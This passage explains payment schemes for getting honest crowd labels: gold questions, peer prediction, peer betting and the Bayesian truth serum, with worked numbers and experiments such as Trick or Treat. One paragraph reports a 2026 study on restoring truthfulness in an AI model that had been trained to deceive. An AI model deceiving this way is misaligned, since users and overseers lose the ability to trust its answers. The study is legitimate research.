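All nine of Shah and Zhou's tasks had right answers. For a subjective label, a worker's "confidence" can only mean confidence that their answer matches the requester's. In the earlier example of mild and harsh comments, if the gold answers come from one randomly chosen person, an offended worker thinks "not offensive" has a 0.736 chance of matching, and an unoffended worker thinks it has a 0.844 chance. At a threshold of 0.75, the offended worker skips and the unoffended worker answers, so every label the requester receives is "not offensive". At a threshold of 0.7, the offended worker also does best to answer "not offensive".

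An ordinary pass mark has the same effect. A requester who is hard to offend might choose ten harsh comments as gold questions, mark them all "not offensive", and set a pass mark of eight. An honest worker with a 30% chance of taking offence at each comment, independently of the others, would pass only 38% of the time, while someone who clicked "not offensive" without reading would always pass. If the requester marked the same comments "offensive", the honest worker would almost never pass. In either case, workers who want the bonus have to learn what the requester finds offensive and report that instead of their own judgment.

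Preference comparisons are no easier to check. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) examine what happens when an expert checks a worker's choices. If 60% of people prefer answer A, and the worker and the expert are both typical, an attentive worker agrees with the expert 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a worker who chooses at random agrees 50% of the time. If 95% prefer A, the attentive worker agrees 90.5% of the time. Agreement on close comparisons therefore gives almost no information about whether a worker is paying attention, and most comparisons were close in three of the four preference datasets studied. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that reliable assessment on these three would take 100 to 500 checked items per worker, even if the checker knew exactly what share of people preferred each answer. A company that could pay experts to check that many items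 could have them do the labelling instead, but it would still need to check the experts' work.

Test questions can be limited to comparisons on which nearly everyone agrees. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend test questions that have a near-certain answer and look like the ordinary items. They find candidates with a reward model, a program trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. In most of the six datasets they tried, the model's prediction matched the human label more than 90% of the time on the 10% of comparisons about which it was most certain.

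In a test with 90 people on the research platform Prolific, they then compared such questions with a standard survey check, an item that tells the worker which option to select. Workers who got all the gold questions right were more accurate on the remaining items than those who missed at least one, and the gap was larger for the disguised questions than for the explicit instructions. This is evidence that disguise matters. But with preferences, accuracy means agreement with an accepted label, so people with common tastes would do well on both the gold questions and the rest even if everyone were equally careful. The gap also does not show that a bonus made anyone more careful, since the questions may only have identified workers who were already careful.

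Adding gold questions reduces the role of luck in who passes, but workers can adjust to the extra questions, which limits the benefit. If effort were fixed, the role of luck would shrink exponentially as the number of questions *n* grew. Liu, Cai and colleagues show that when workers choose their effort, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*). At that rate, going from 25 to 100 gold questions would reduce it by a factor of about 2.4. The decline is slower because, as the test becomes more precise, workers can reduce their effort until they are only just above the pass mark.

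Near-certain questions also check a worker's attention only on items where nearly everybody agrees. The requester has to hope that the worker takes as much care over items that divide opinion, where an honest answer is most useful.

A requester can check workers without imposing an answer by asking the same worker about the same item twice. Liu, Wang and colleagues find that when opinions are closely divided, this takes fewer checks than comparing workers' answers with an expert's, provided that careful workers seldom change their minds. But their model assumes that careless workers choose at random, and repeated questions would not catch a worker who always clicks "not offensive", because those answers are consistent.

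Consistency checks can also change the result they are supposed to protect. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied two datasets of human feedback for training AI models and found that removing highly inconsistent workers reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. It also moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The study found that these workers' inconsistency leaned in a particular direction. If they had been clicking evenly at random, removing them would mostly have made existing majorities larger. Some of them may have had no opinion to report, and others only a weak one.

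### Making a few checks go further

Goel and Faltings propose Deep Bayesian Trust, a scheme that needs gold questions for only a handful of workers. It grades everyone else by comparing them with workers already graded.

Take the tree photographs, half of which show a tree. Gold questions have shown that Anna is right 90% of the time. Ben labels some of the same ordinary photographs and matches Anna on 74% of them. If Ben is right with probability *b*, and the two make their mistakes independently, they match when both are right or both are wrong:

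0.9*b* + 0.1(1 − *b*) = 0.74, so *b* = 0.8.

Ben's answers can now be used to grade someone else. The full method estimates Ben's accuracy separately for photographs with and without a tree, and pays a fixed sum multiplied by

(share right with a tree) + (share right without one) − 1.

Ben scores 0.6. A random clicker scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, and a worker who always clicks "tree" also scores 0. Someone who deliberately reverses every answer scores below zero. The grader need not be accurate or even honest, because the calculation corrects for the grader's known error rate. The calculation fails only if the grader's answers are unrelated to the truth.

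This scheme gives a stronger guarantee than an equilibrium, because honest work pays best whatever the other workers do, as long as the payment is large enough to cover the effort. The proof assumes that workers are better than chance, share many items with their grader and treat all the items in a batch the same way. In simulations, Goel and Faltings gave 30 gold tasks to five workers and graded another 775 through the chain. They mixed equal proportions of honest workers, workers who answered without looking at the task and workers who reversed their answers. Only the honest workers earned a clearly positive reward. In a small trial on Mechanical Turk with difficult yes-or-no questions about language, workers under the scheme took longer and were more accurate.

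The scheme still needs some tasks with a known truth at the start of the chain. For the comments, the requester could perhaps establish that a few are mild and a few are harsh, then score workers on how well their "offensive" labels track harshness. An honest worker with average reactions would score 0.30 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.25 and a blind clicker would score zero, so honesty would pay. But a worker who takes offence at 10% of harsh comments and no mild ones would score only 0.10 for equally honest work. Goel and Faltings call their payments fair because they depend only on a worker's own accuracy, but when the question is a matter of taste, this means paying workers according to their taste.

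ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers to their own question and asks which is better. OpenAI cannot plant gold questions in these conversations, and users have no financial reason to take care. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest taking the two answers from different models, one known to be better than the other. Attentive users should prefer the better model's answer more often, and careless ones should pick each model about half the time.

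If attentive people prefer the stronger model in a share *μ* of comparisons, a user with attentiveness *η* (0 for coin-flipping, 1 for full attention) picks it with probability

½ + *η*(*μ* − ½).

With *μ* = 0.7, a user who picks the stronger model 62% of the time has an estimated attentiveness of 0.6. But one user's record is weak evidence, since even after 100 comparisons the margin of error runs from about 0.1 to 1 (full attention). Cai and Li therefore combine many users' records to estimate how attentiveness varies among them, then use that estimate to judge each user. In their experiments, keeping only the labels of users judged attentive improved the models trained on them.

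The filter depends on knowing *μ*. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time may be fully attentive if *μ* is 0.6, or barely attentive if *μ* is 1, and the choices alone cannot distinguish these cases. Cai and Li assume that *μ* is the same for everyone and propose to estimate it from a few tens of comparisons labelled by engineers or language experts. That seems optimistic, since with 30 labels the estimate for a true value of 0.7 could fall anywhere between about 0.53 and 0.87. Estimating *μ* this way also brings back the requester's opinion, so a careful user who likes the weaker model's shorter answers would look careless, and the filter would drop their labels.

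### Paying workers to match each other

Output agreement does not need an answer from the requester. Two workers label the same item without communicating, and each earns a bonus if their labels match. The scheme is cheap and easy to explain, and it works well for the photographs. If workers are right 90% of the time, an honest worker matches an honest colleague with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and a worker who reports the opposite of what they see matches an honest colleague with probability 0.18.

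With the comments it goes wrong. Suppose that everyone else is honest and a match earns 10 cents.

| The worker's own reaction | Chance of a match if honest | Chance of a match if lying | Gain from lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offended | 0.264 | 0.736 | 4.7 cents |
| Not offended | 0.844 | 0.156 | −6.9 cents |

Offended workers can nearly triple their chance of a bonus by lying. If they all lied, the share of "offensive" labels would fall from 17.5% to zero. Some would accept earning less because they dislike lying, but the loss grows with the bonus. At 1 cent per match, they would lose an average of about half a cent for each honest "offensive" label, and at 10 cents per match, nearly five cents.

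Agreement pay makes honesty an equilibrium only if workers with each opinion expect it to be the most common answer among their peers. With two options, both groups must expect to be in the majority, which is possible when items differ enough. If harsh comments offended 80% of people and mild ones 10%, offended workers would expect 72% of their peers to agree with them, and unoffended workers would expect 77% to. Goel and Faltings also note that simple output agreement needs strong assumptions about how workers' observations are related. A requester who wants to hear from a known minority can be fairly sure that the condition fails.

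Even where honesty is an equilibrium, another equilibrium pays more. If every worker clicks "tree" on every photograph, everyone matches all the time instead of 82% of the time, and nobody has to look at the photographs. This is an uninformative equilibrium, in which all workers follow a rule that ignores the item and no worker gains by abandoning it alone. Workers can reach it without conspiring, since "not offensive" is an obvious choice when most comments offend few people. Later schemes reduce the problem by adjusting the payment for how common each answer is.

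Some experimental evidence seems to favour payments based on peers. *Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) tested fourteen social and financial incentive conditions on workers doing content analysis in an online labour market. Workers were more accurate when they were asked to think about how their peers would respond and money depended on it. The other incentives generally had weak effects. Workers in India did significantly worse than those in the United States under every kind of incentive, perhaps because they were less familiar with the material, which payment cannot change.

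These results concern accuracy, so the questions needed accepted answers. Thinking about what others will say can help with such questions, because the common answer is often right and a worker who has misunderstood the question may notice the mistake. But a worker asked whether a joke is offensive might replace a sincere opinion with the majority's, and the requester would see agreement rise in both cases.

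Raters can also face pressure to agree without a bonus. In an investigation that the sociologist Casilli reproduces, one Google rater said that a second rater receives the same case and the two hold a "consensus meeting" if their ratings differ. She said that "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Casilli, who is quoted in the article, says that people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation may sway such decisions. The account comes from one anonymous worker, and some meetings presumably correct real mistakes. But a rater who dreads the meeting can avoid it by submitting whatever the other rater is likely to choose, just as an offended worker would to earn the 10 cents. Google says the ratings are one of many measures of how well its systems work and do not directly affect its models.

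## Paying workers for how well their label predicts another's

Agreement pay fails in the comment example because offended workers know they are in the minority. But an offended worker still puts the chance that a peer is offended at 0.264, while an unoffended worker puts it at 0.156. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, showed how a payment can use that difference. The requester turns each label into a forecast of another worker's label and pays for the forecast's accuracy rather than for a match. They called this the peer-prediction method, and the name now covers any payment that scores a report by its statistical relation to other workers' reports.

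### From a label to a forecast

The method has four steps.

1. Each worker reads the comment and reports a label without seeing anyone else's.
2. For each worker, the requester picks a peer who labelled the same comment.
3. The requester works out how likely the peer is to give each answer if both labels are honest. A label of "offensive" becomes a forecast of 0.264 that the peer will say "offensive", and a label of "not offensive" becomes a forecast of 0.156.
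4. The requester applies a proper scoring rule to this forecast and the peer's actual label, and pays the worker the result.

With the logarithmic rule, the payment is

*a* × ln *g*(peer's report | worker's report) + *k*.

Here *g* is the probability that the forecast gave to the peer's actual answer, and the requester chooses the constants *a* and *k*. With *a* = 1 and *k* = 0, the scores in the comment example are:

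| Worker's report | Peer reports "offensive" | Peer reports "not offensive" |
|---|---|---|
| "Offensive" | ln 0.264 = −1.33 | ln 0.736 = −0.31 |
| "Not offensive" | ln 0.156 = −1.86 | ln 0.844 = −0.17 |

The scores are negative because the logarithm of a probability is negative, but a large enough *k* makes every payment positive without changing which report pays best.

Suppose the peer is honest. An offended worker who reports "offensive" expects

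0.264 × (−1.33) + 0.736 × (−0.31) = −0.58,

and one who lies expects

0.264 × (−1.86) + 0.736 × (−0.17) = −0.62.

An unoffended worker expects −0.43 for honesty and −0.47 for lying. Compared with reporting "offensive", reporting "not offensive" gains 0.14 when the peer took no offence and loses 0.53 when the peer did, so it is better only if the worker thinks the chance of an offended peer is below about 21%. Unoffended workers put the chance below that threshold and offended workers put it above, although both groups think an offended peer is unlikely.

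The general proof that honesty pays best assumes that the worker trusts the peer to be honest. The worker then has a belief about what the peer will report, and if the worker labels honestly, the requester scores exactly that belief. Any other label makes the requester score a different forecast, for which a proper scoring rule pays less on average. The proof requires different opinions to lead to different forecasts, a condition that Miller and colleagues call stochastic relevance. They show that when items really do differ in how people react to them, this condition fails only by numerical coincidence.

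Workers don't have to calculate anything, but they have to trust that the requester has calculated correctly. That trust may be hard to earn. In the example, honest workers average −0.58 when a comment offends them and −0.43 when it doesn't, because offence is harder to predict. Someone who is often offended could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that honesty is costing them money. Miller and colleagues suggest that outside experts or auditors could vouch for the system.

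The proof also assumes that workers care only about their average pay. Workers who dislike risk might choose the label with the steadier payment. The requester can reduce this risk by scoring each worker against several peers and paying the average. Another option is to pay in lottery tickets for a fixed prize, so that a better score means a better chance of winning.

### What it costs to make reading worthwhile

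The difference between −0.58 and −0.62 gives offended workers a reason to be honest once they have read the comment, but workers also need a reason to read it. If everyone else is honest, a worker who reads and reports honestly averages −0.458, and one who clicks "not offensive" without reading averages −0.465. Reading takes 1 cent's worth of effort, so the requester must multiply the scores by about 150 to make the difference worth a cent. If the requester then adds a constant so that no payment is negative, an honest label costs about $2.09 on average.

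Other payments with the same incentives are much cheaper. Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, used a computer to find the payments that cost the requester least while keeping honesty the best choice. When each report is compared with one other, the cheapest scheme pays only if the two match, and pays more for a match on the less expected answer. In their example, customers rate a plumber whom they expect to do good work 75% of the time. Each customer earns $2.62 if both complain and $1.54 if both give favourable reports. Honesty then pays at least $1 more on average than lying, whatever the customer experienced.

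For the comments, the requester could pay 52.8 cents when both workers say "offensive", 11.2 cents when both say "not offensive", and nothing otherwise. Honest workers would earn 10.2 cents on average, while workers who clicked either answer without reading would earn 9.2 cents. The difference of about one cent would be just enough to compensate for the effort of reading. This scheme resembles agreement pay, but it pays more for a match on "offensive" to make up for the lower chance of one.

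### When everyone gives the same answer

All of this assumes that the peer is honest. If every worker always reports "not offensive", each scores ln 0.844 = −0.17, compared with an average of −0.46 when everyone is honest. No worker gains by switching to "offensive", which would lower their score to −0.31. This uninformative equilibrium pays better than honesty, and it also saves workers the effort of reading.

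Always saying "offensive" is an equilibrium too. Under the logarithmic rule it pays badly (−1.33), so workers have little reason to settle on it. Under the cheaper matching payments, it would earn everyone 52.8 cents a comment, about five times the honest average. Jurca and Faltings show that with two possible answers and one peer per worker, at least one constant answer always pays more than honesty. This is because workers who all give the best-paid answer avoid the lower payments that honest workers earn when they disagree.

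No choice of payments removes every uninformative equilibrium. The requester sees only reports, and if everyone else's reports ignore the comment, a worker learns nothing about what will pay by reading it. Jurca and Faltings prove this for workers who can agree on their roles in advance. Honesty can be worthwhile only if "offensive" pays more than "not offensive" for some number *n* of "offensive" reports among a worker's peers. If *n* + 1 workers always say "offensive" and the rest always say "not offensive", each worker in the "offensive" group has *n* peers saying the same, and so has no reason to switch. If somebody in the other group wants to switch, that person moves to the "offensive" group and the check is repeated. The moves continue until nobody wants to switch, which happens at the latest when everyone says "offensive".

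The requester can make these equilibria harder to reach or less profitable. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing each worker's peer at random after the reports are in, so that workers don't know whom to coordinate with. They also show how to make the payments add up to zero by subtracting another worker's score from each worker's own. A group that agrees to say "not offensive" then gains nothing from its high scores, although it still saves the effort of reading.

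Jurca and Faltings instead score each worker against at least three others. Because honest people do not always agree, the requester can hold down the pay for unanimity and also reward reports that match all but one of the others. For the plumber, they calculate these payments in dollars:

| Favourable reports among the other three | Pay for a complaint | Pay for a favourable report |
|---|---|---|
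| 0 | 1.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.52 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.30 |

If all four customers give the same answer regardless of the plumber's work, each earns slightly less than the honest average of about $1.30. A stricter design pays almost nothing for unanimity, $12.37 for a complaint when one of the other three reports is favourable, and $6.29 for a favourable report when two of the others are. Under this design, honesty is the only equilibrium in which all customers follow the same rule, but an honest report costs about $1.82 on average. Customers can still coordinate by taking different roles, for example if three always praise the plumber and one always complains.

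A variant with a token payment for unanimity leaves only three equilibria for a group of four: honesty, constant praise and constant complaint. If one of the four is certain to be honest, honesty is the only equilibrium for the other three. None of these designs works if workers tell each other their reports after seeing the item. A worker who knows the others' reports also knows what each label will pay, and that amount is the same whether or not the comment was offensive.

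### What the requester has to know

To turn a label into a forecast, the requester needs to know how common harsh comments are and how often each type of comment offends people. The original method also assumes that all workers know these numbers and agree on them. Small errors in the requester's numbers can make lying more profitable than honesty. If the requester believes that harsh comments offend 40% of people when the true figure is 30%, the forecasts become 0.361 for "offensive" and 0.185 for "not offensive". An offended worker's belief, 0.264, is closer to the "not offensive" forecast, and the worker can expect to earn more by lying under both the logarithmic and the quadratic rule.

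Miller and colleagues propose estimating the numbers from past ratings. A website could sort its products into nine types, from those that 10% of customers liked to those that 90% liked, and count how many products belong to each. Witkowski and Parkes point out that this is circular. The requester can trust those ratings only if past customers were honest without being paid for it, in which case the scheme is unnecessary. A requester could avoid this problem by paying for a careful, closely supervised sample of judgements, but would need a new sample whenever the mix of comments changed.

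Workers may also know something about their peers that the requester's forecast leaves out. Miller and colleagues give the example of an economist on a mixed panel who can guess how the computer scientists will judge a proposal. If the forecast ignores this knowledge, she may earn more by moving her rating towards theirs. Miller and colleagues suggest asking for separate ratings of the proposal as economics and as computer science, so that she can report both her own opinion and her guess about theirs.

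In Witkowski and Parkes's scheme, the requester doesn't need to know each worker's beliefs. Workers give one forecast before they see the item and another afterwards. For example, a worker might put the chance that a peer will find a comment offensive at 0.175 before reading it and 0.264 afterwards. Since the forecast rose, the requester infers that the worker found the comment offensive. The worker's pay is the sum of two quadratic scores, one for each forecast. Both forecasts are scored against the peer's opinion, which the requester infers from the change in the peer's own forecasts. As long as the peer is honest, a worker does best by stating their real beliefs both times, whatever those beliefs are.

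In a simpler version, the worker gives a forecast before reading and a label afterwards. The requester raises the forecast by a fixed amount if the label is "offensive", lowers it by the same amount if the label is "not offensive", and then scores the result. Suppose the amount is 0.04 and an offended worker's forecast was 0.175. An honest label moves it to 0.215, closer to the worker's real belief of 0.264, while a lie moves it further away, to 0.135. The worker could still gain by slightly misstating the first forecast, so Witkowski and Parkes build that adjustment into the payment. The requester no longer needs to know anyone's beliefs, only a minimum for how much an opinion changes a worker's forecast.

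Workers must also give a forecast for every item before seeing it. This is natural for a hotel guest, who can give a forecast when booking and a rating after the stay, but tedious for someone who labels hundreds of comments in a day. Both versions work only for questions with two answers. Workers who all forecast and report "offensive" would also still predict one another almost perfectly. The Bayesian truth serum asks for forecasts too, but uses them to reward answers that turn out more common than workers predicted.

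A language model can supply the forecasts instead. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) scores one AI model's answer by how much it helps a second model predict a third model's answer. Training on these scores restored most of the truthfulness that a model had lost when it was trained to deceive, even when the model making the predictions was about 60 times smaller.

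### Betting on other people's answers

The payment rules so far are hard to explain to a worker in a sentence or two. *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025) replaces the scoring rule with a bet. The requester announces the share of people expected to answer "yes". Workers who answer "yes" earn the actual share minus the announced share, multiplied by a stake, and workers who answer "no" earn the negative of that amount. Workers answer only one question, and they need to agree only on the announced share, not on all the beliefs behind it.

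With a stake of $1 and an announced share of 17.5% for "offensive", offended workers expect the actual share to be 26.4%, so they expect to win 8.9 cents by labeling the comment offensive. Unoffended workers expect a share of 15.6%, so they expect to win 1.9 cents by labeling it not offensive. Across all comments, an honest worker wins 3.1 cents on average, while one who clicks without reading averages nothing. A stake of about 32 cents would therefore cover reading effort worth 1 cent. Some individual bets lose money, so the requester has to add a base fee.

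Workers could still all give the same answer without reading. To make that unprofitable, the requester cancels every bet if the answers are unanimous. Baillon and colleagues prove that workers then earn more from honest effort than in the equilibria where nobody makes an effort, if the stake is large enough. But the rule is fragile, because if a single worker clicks "offensive" and the rest click "not offensive", the bets stand and the rest win almost 17.5 cents each.

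Baillon and colleagues tested the bet on 210 students from Prolific. Participants saw ten pairs of boxes filled with yellow and blue balls in unknown proportions, and said which box in each pair they thought was the "actual" one. They could guess straight away, or first count the zeros in a grid of digits to see one ball from the actual box. One group received a flat £3.25, another also gained 20p for each right answer and lost 20p for each wrong one, and a third bet on the other participants' choices. If 60 of every 100 people were expected to pick a box and 82 did, those who picked it won 22p.

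Many people on flat pay did the counting anyway. Betting on peers raised the share of tasks on which people counted by about 16 percentage points (margin of error 5 to 27), roughly two-thirds of the 23-point increase from paying for answers that matched the truth. The experimenters could announce a fair price for every bet because they knew the proportion of balls across each pair of boxes. A requester with a new set of comments would have to estimate that price.

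Their second study asked people in Britain whether they had recently broken Covid-19 guidelines, for example by standing too close to someone in a queue. The announced share for each question was the previous week's rate of admissions. People who bet admitted to more breaches than people on a flat fee, and a further check showed that merely seeing last week's rate had not changed their answers. More admissions probably mean more honesty on a mildly embarrassing question, but nobody knows who had actually broken the guidelines. Some participants may have answered "yes" because they expected the rate to rise.

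### Trick or treat

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) is the most direct test of whether people choose honesty or an uninformative equilibrium. In it, 1,988 Mechanical Turk workers played 861 games based on a Halloween story. A group of children visit a house, which is equally likely to be type A or type B. M&M's make up 20% of the sweets at type A houses and 70% at type B houses, and the rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one sweet. A clown then asks the children what they got and pays them according to their claims.

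The sweet is the private signal and the claim is the report. Players knew all the probabilities, so the game met the assumptions of peer prediction better than any real labelling task could. Players also expected a peer to have the same kind of sweet as they did (with probability 59% for M&M's and 66% for gummy bears), so nobody had to report an answer they thought unpopular.

Groups of three or four stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds. They could not talk, but after each round they saw a summary of what the others had claimed. Players earned $1 for taking part and a bonus equal to their average reward per round. In the first two treatments, a player's reward depended on the claim of one randomly chosen peer:

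| Player's claim | Peer's claim | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M&M's | M&M's | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| M&M's | Gummy bears | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Gummy bears | M&M's | $0.30 | $0.10 |
| Gummy bears | Gummy bears | $1.20 | $1.50 |

In Treatment 1, always claiming M&M's was the best-paid equilibrium. Treatment 2 made the two constant answers equally profitable, in the hope that players would find it harder to settle on one. Treatments 3 and 4 used groups of four and the approach of Jurca and Faltings, with rewards that depended on all three of the other claims:

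| M&M's claims by the other three | Treatment 3: claim M&M's | Treatment 3: claim gummy bears | Treatment 4: claim M&M's | Treatment 4: claim gummy bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.90 | $0.80 | $0.10 | $0.15 |
| 1 | $0.10 | $1.50 | $0.10 | $0.90 |
| 2 | $1.50 | $0.10 | $1.50 | $0.15 |
| 3 | $0.80 | $0.90 | $0.15 | $0.10 |

In Treatment 3, it was an equilibrium for three players always to claim one sweet and the fourth always to claim the other, but unanimity was not an equilibrium. In Treatment 4, unanimity was an equilibrium, but it paid only 15 cents a round, against an average of 50 cents if everyone was honest. In Treatment 5, people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round, whatever they claimed.

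Gao and colleagues left out 37 games in which a player lost connection. They used a statistical model to infer each player's strategy from the whole sequence of sweets and claims, because a single claim doesn't reveal it. Someone who always says "M&M's", for example, is sometimes telling the truth. A simpler count of which claims fitted which strategy gave almost the same results.

| Treatment | Games analysed | Average reward if all were honest | Actual average reward | Games that ended with all players honest |
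|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | $0.91 | $1.13 | about 5% |
| 2 | 104 | $0.98 | $1.05 | under 4% |
| 3 | 103 | $0.90 | $0.87 | none |
| 4 | 103 | $0.50 | $0.57 | none |

Players could not talk to one another, but in many games they still settled on an equilibrium that made their reports worthless. In Treatment 1, the share of games in which everyone always claimed M&M's grew from 8% to about 46%. A third of the players used this strategy from the start and another third switched to it. In Treatment 2, 36% of games settled on gummy bears, although M&M's paid just as well. Gummy bears were slightly more common (55% of sweets), and players said in the exit survey that they had noticed this and used it to coordinate.

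Treatments 3 and 4 prevented most of this coordination without making players honest. Fewer than 5% of games in Treatment 3 reached the three-against-one arrangement, and more than half the players claimed sweets almost at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what paid. In Treatment 4, fewer than 2% of games ended with everyone claiming M&M's, but 26% of players had adopted that claim by the end and may have been drawn by the $1.50 in that column.

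The payments meant to reward honesty seem to have made it much rarer. Two-thirds of the people on flat pay were honest in every round, compared with about 15% of individual players in Treatment 1, 20% in Treatment 3 and 16% in Treatment 4. Comparing individuals is fairer than comparing the share of games that ended honest, which exaggerates the difference because one dishonest player is enough to keep a game from counting as honest. If two-thirds of players had been honest independently of one another, all three members of a group would have been honest only about 30% of the time.

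The experiment implies less about labelling because players saw their sweet without any effort, so flat pay gave them no reason to misreport it. Workers labelling a long comment can save time by not reading it, and under flat pay many do. Gao and colleagues accept that peer prediction may be more useful when honest work takes much more effort than gaming the payments. But in that case workers would also save more effort by agreeing to ignore the comments.

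Gao and colleagues' instructions stressed that players could claim either sweet and that the clown could not check, because Mechanical Turk workers tend to associate misreporting with punishment. This probably also removed most of the discomfort that restrains people from lying. The people on flat pay read the same story and were mostly honest, so the permission alone cannot explain the difference. But they also played alone and saw nobody else's claims, so some of the gap may come from the other players watching the same partners for 20 rounds, which is how they learned to coordinate. A requester can match each worker with a new stranger on every item and keep the reports secret, and Gao and colleagues propose changing partners in future tests.

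### Making honesty the obvious choice

Miller and colleagues expected people to settle naturally on the honest equilibrium, because workers have few chances to talk and many prefer to tell the truth. After the Halloween experiment, Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) replied in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that a requester can do more to encourage honesty. The players in the experiment had seen the payments, but nobody had told them that honesty was an equilibrium. A real requester would explain that honesty pays best as long as others are honest too.

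Kong and colleagues also prove that, for questions with two answers, choosing the scoring rule carefully and slightly changing the method can make honesty pay strictly more than every other equilibrium, including those in which workers choose at random. The requester still has to know the common prior, and one answer has to be more common than the other. If both were equally common, workers who all reversed their answers would produce the same pattern of reports as honest workers, so no scheme could pay the honest workers more.

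The proof shows that honesty pays more, but workers still have to recognise that it does. In Treatment 4, honesty paid more than three times as much as unanimity, yet no game ended with everyone honest. Players saw a table of eight payments and got no advice. Participants in the peer-betting study had a rule they could understand, and they made more effort than people on flat pay. A fairer test of Kong and colleagues' reply would combine their payments with a plain explanation, on a task that takes effort.

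## The Bayesian truth serum: rewarding answers more common than predicted

Peer prediction works only if the requester can turn a label into a good forecast of other people's labels. In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) proposed asking the workers for these forecasts. Each worker gives an answer and estimates what share of all the workers will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than the workers predicted. Researchers have since tested the Bayesian truth serum (BTS) in experiments with more than 13,000 people, and the results conflict.

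### The two parts of the score

The first part is the information score, which depends on the worker's answer:

ln(actual share of workers who gave that answer ÷ average forecast of that share).

The average here is the geometric mean, found by multiplying all *n* forecasts together and taking the *n*th root. The score is positive when the answer is more common than this average forecast and negative when less common.

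Suppose a large crowd labels each comment in the example of mild and harsh comments, and everyone is honest. Offended workers forecast that 26.4% of the crowd will say "offensive", and unoffended workers forecast 15.6%.

| | Harsh comment | Mild comment |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share of "offensive" labels | 30% | 5% |
| Average forecast of that share | 18.3% | 16.0% |
| Score for answering "offensive" | +0.50 | −1.16 |
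| Score for answering "not offensive" | −0.15 | +0.13 |

An offended worker doesn't know which kind of comment it is, but puts the chance that it is harsh at 0.857. The expected score for honesty is therefore

0.857 × 0.50 + 0.143 × (−1.16) = +0.26,

and the expected score for lying is

0.857 × (−0.15) + 0.143 × 0.13 = −0.11.

An unoffended worker expects +0.01 for honesty and −0.46 for lying. Both groups expect to earn more by answering honestly, even though offended workers know they are in the minority.

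An offended worker expects about 26% of the crowd to be offended. The same worker expects the average forecast to be only about 18%, because most of the crowd probably took no offence and will make lower forecasts. To this worker, "offensive" is therefore likely to be more common than forecast. Unoffended workers reason the same way about "not offensive".

Honest workers can still score badly on a single item, for example when they label a mild comment offensive. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, compare this to a school test. Two pupils who disagree cannot both be right, but each does best by writing the answer they believe, and a wrong answer doesn't show that a pupil cheated.

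The second part of the score gives workers a reason to forecast carefully. If a share *x* of the crowd says "offensive" and the worker forecast *y*, it is

*α* × [*x* ln(*y*/*x*) + (1 − *x*) ln((1 − *y*)/(1 − *x*))].

This is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. The requester chooses the constant *α*, which must be positive. If *α* is 1, the crowd's scores add up to zero, so the requester knows the total bill in advance.

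With *α* = 1, honest workers in the comment example score zero on average. A worker who skips the reading, answers "not offensive" and forecasts 17.5% scores −0.07 on average. If reading takes effort that workers value at 1 cent, the requester would have to pay about 14 cents per point to make it worthwhile, and add about 19 cents per label to keep honest workers from ever owing money. The logarithmic version of peer prediction cost $2.09 per label. BTS costs less because it compares each worker with a whole crowd, while peer prediction relies on one peer's reaction, which is much noisier.

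But the requester then has to pay a crowd for every comment, and forecasting takes effort too. As a partial remedy, Weaver and Prelec suggest having a few randomly chosen people make forecasts while the rest only answer.

### What the proof assumes

Prelec proves that honesty is an equilibrium under several assumptions. The proof assumes that workers have a common prior and update it in the same way, so everyone who takes offence makes the same forecast. It also assumes that they try to maximise their expected score and trust the others to be honest, and that the crowd is so large that no single answer noticeably changes the shares. The requester doesn't need to know the prior, which is the main advantage over the original peer prediction method.

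Weaver and Prelec admit that real people are unlikely to meet these conditions. They doubt that anyone has a prior belief unaffected by their own opinion, and note that people who share an opinion often make quite different forecasts.

The idea that people see their own opinion as common has better support. Weaver and Prelec cite an experiment by Ross, Greene and House (1977), who asked students to walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". Students who were willing to do it gave higher estimates of how many others would be willing. Dozens of studies found the same pattern, which psychologists at first regarded as a bias. Dawes later argued that it can be rational, because a person's own choice is a sample of one from the population.

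The pattern holds on average, but BTS can fail for workers who know they are unusual. An easily offended worker might find a comment offensive but expect only 15% of others to agree. If this worker thinks the average forecast will be 18%, they will expect to earn more by answering "not offensive".

BTS also has equilibria in which the answers reveal nothing about what workers think. If everyone answers "not offensive" and predicts that everyone will, each worker scores zero, which is also the average score when everyone answers honestly.

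### Small groups and simpler payments

A requester who collects only a handful of labels per comment can't rely on the proof that honesty is the best strategy. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, give an example with three people in which lying earns a higher expected score. An item is good with probability 0.7, and 80% of people like a good item while 10% like a bad one. Someone who likes the item expects a score of −0.45 for saying so and +0.30 for lying. In a very large crowd, they would expect +0.19 for honesty and −0.24 for lying.

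The trouble comes from a correction for small groups, which adds one imaginary answer of each kind so that no share is ever zero. With three people, the formula compares the forecasts with shares calculated from one real answer and two imaginary ones, so the share of favourable answers can only be one-third or two-thirds. Someone who likes the item forecasts 76%, and someone who doesn't like it forecasts 34%. A favourable answer is therefore always less common than forecast.

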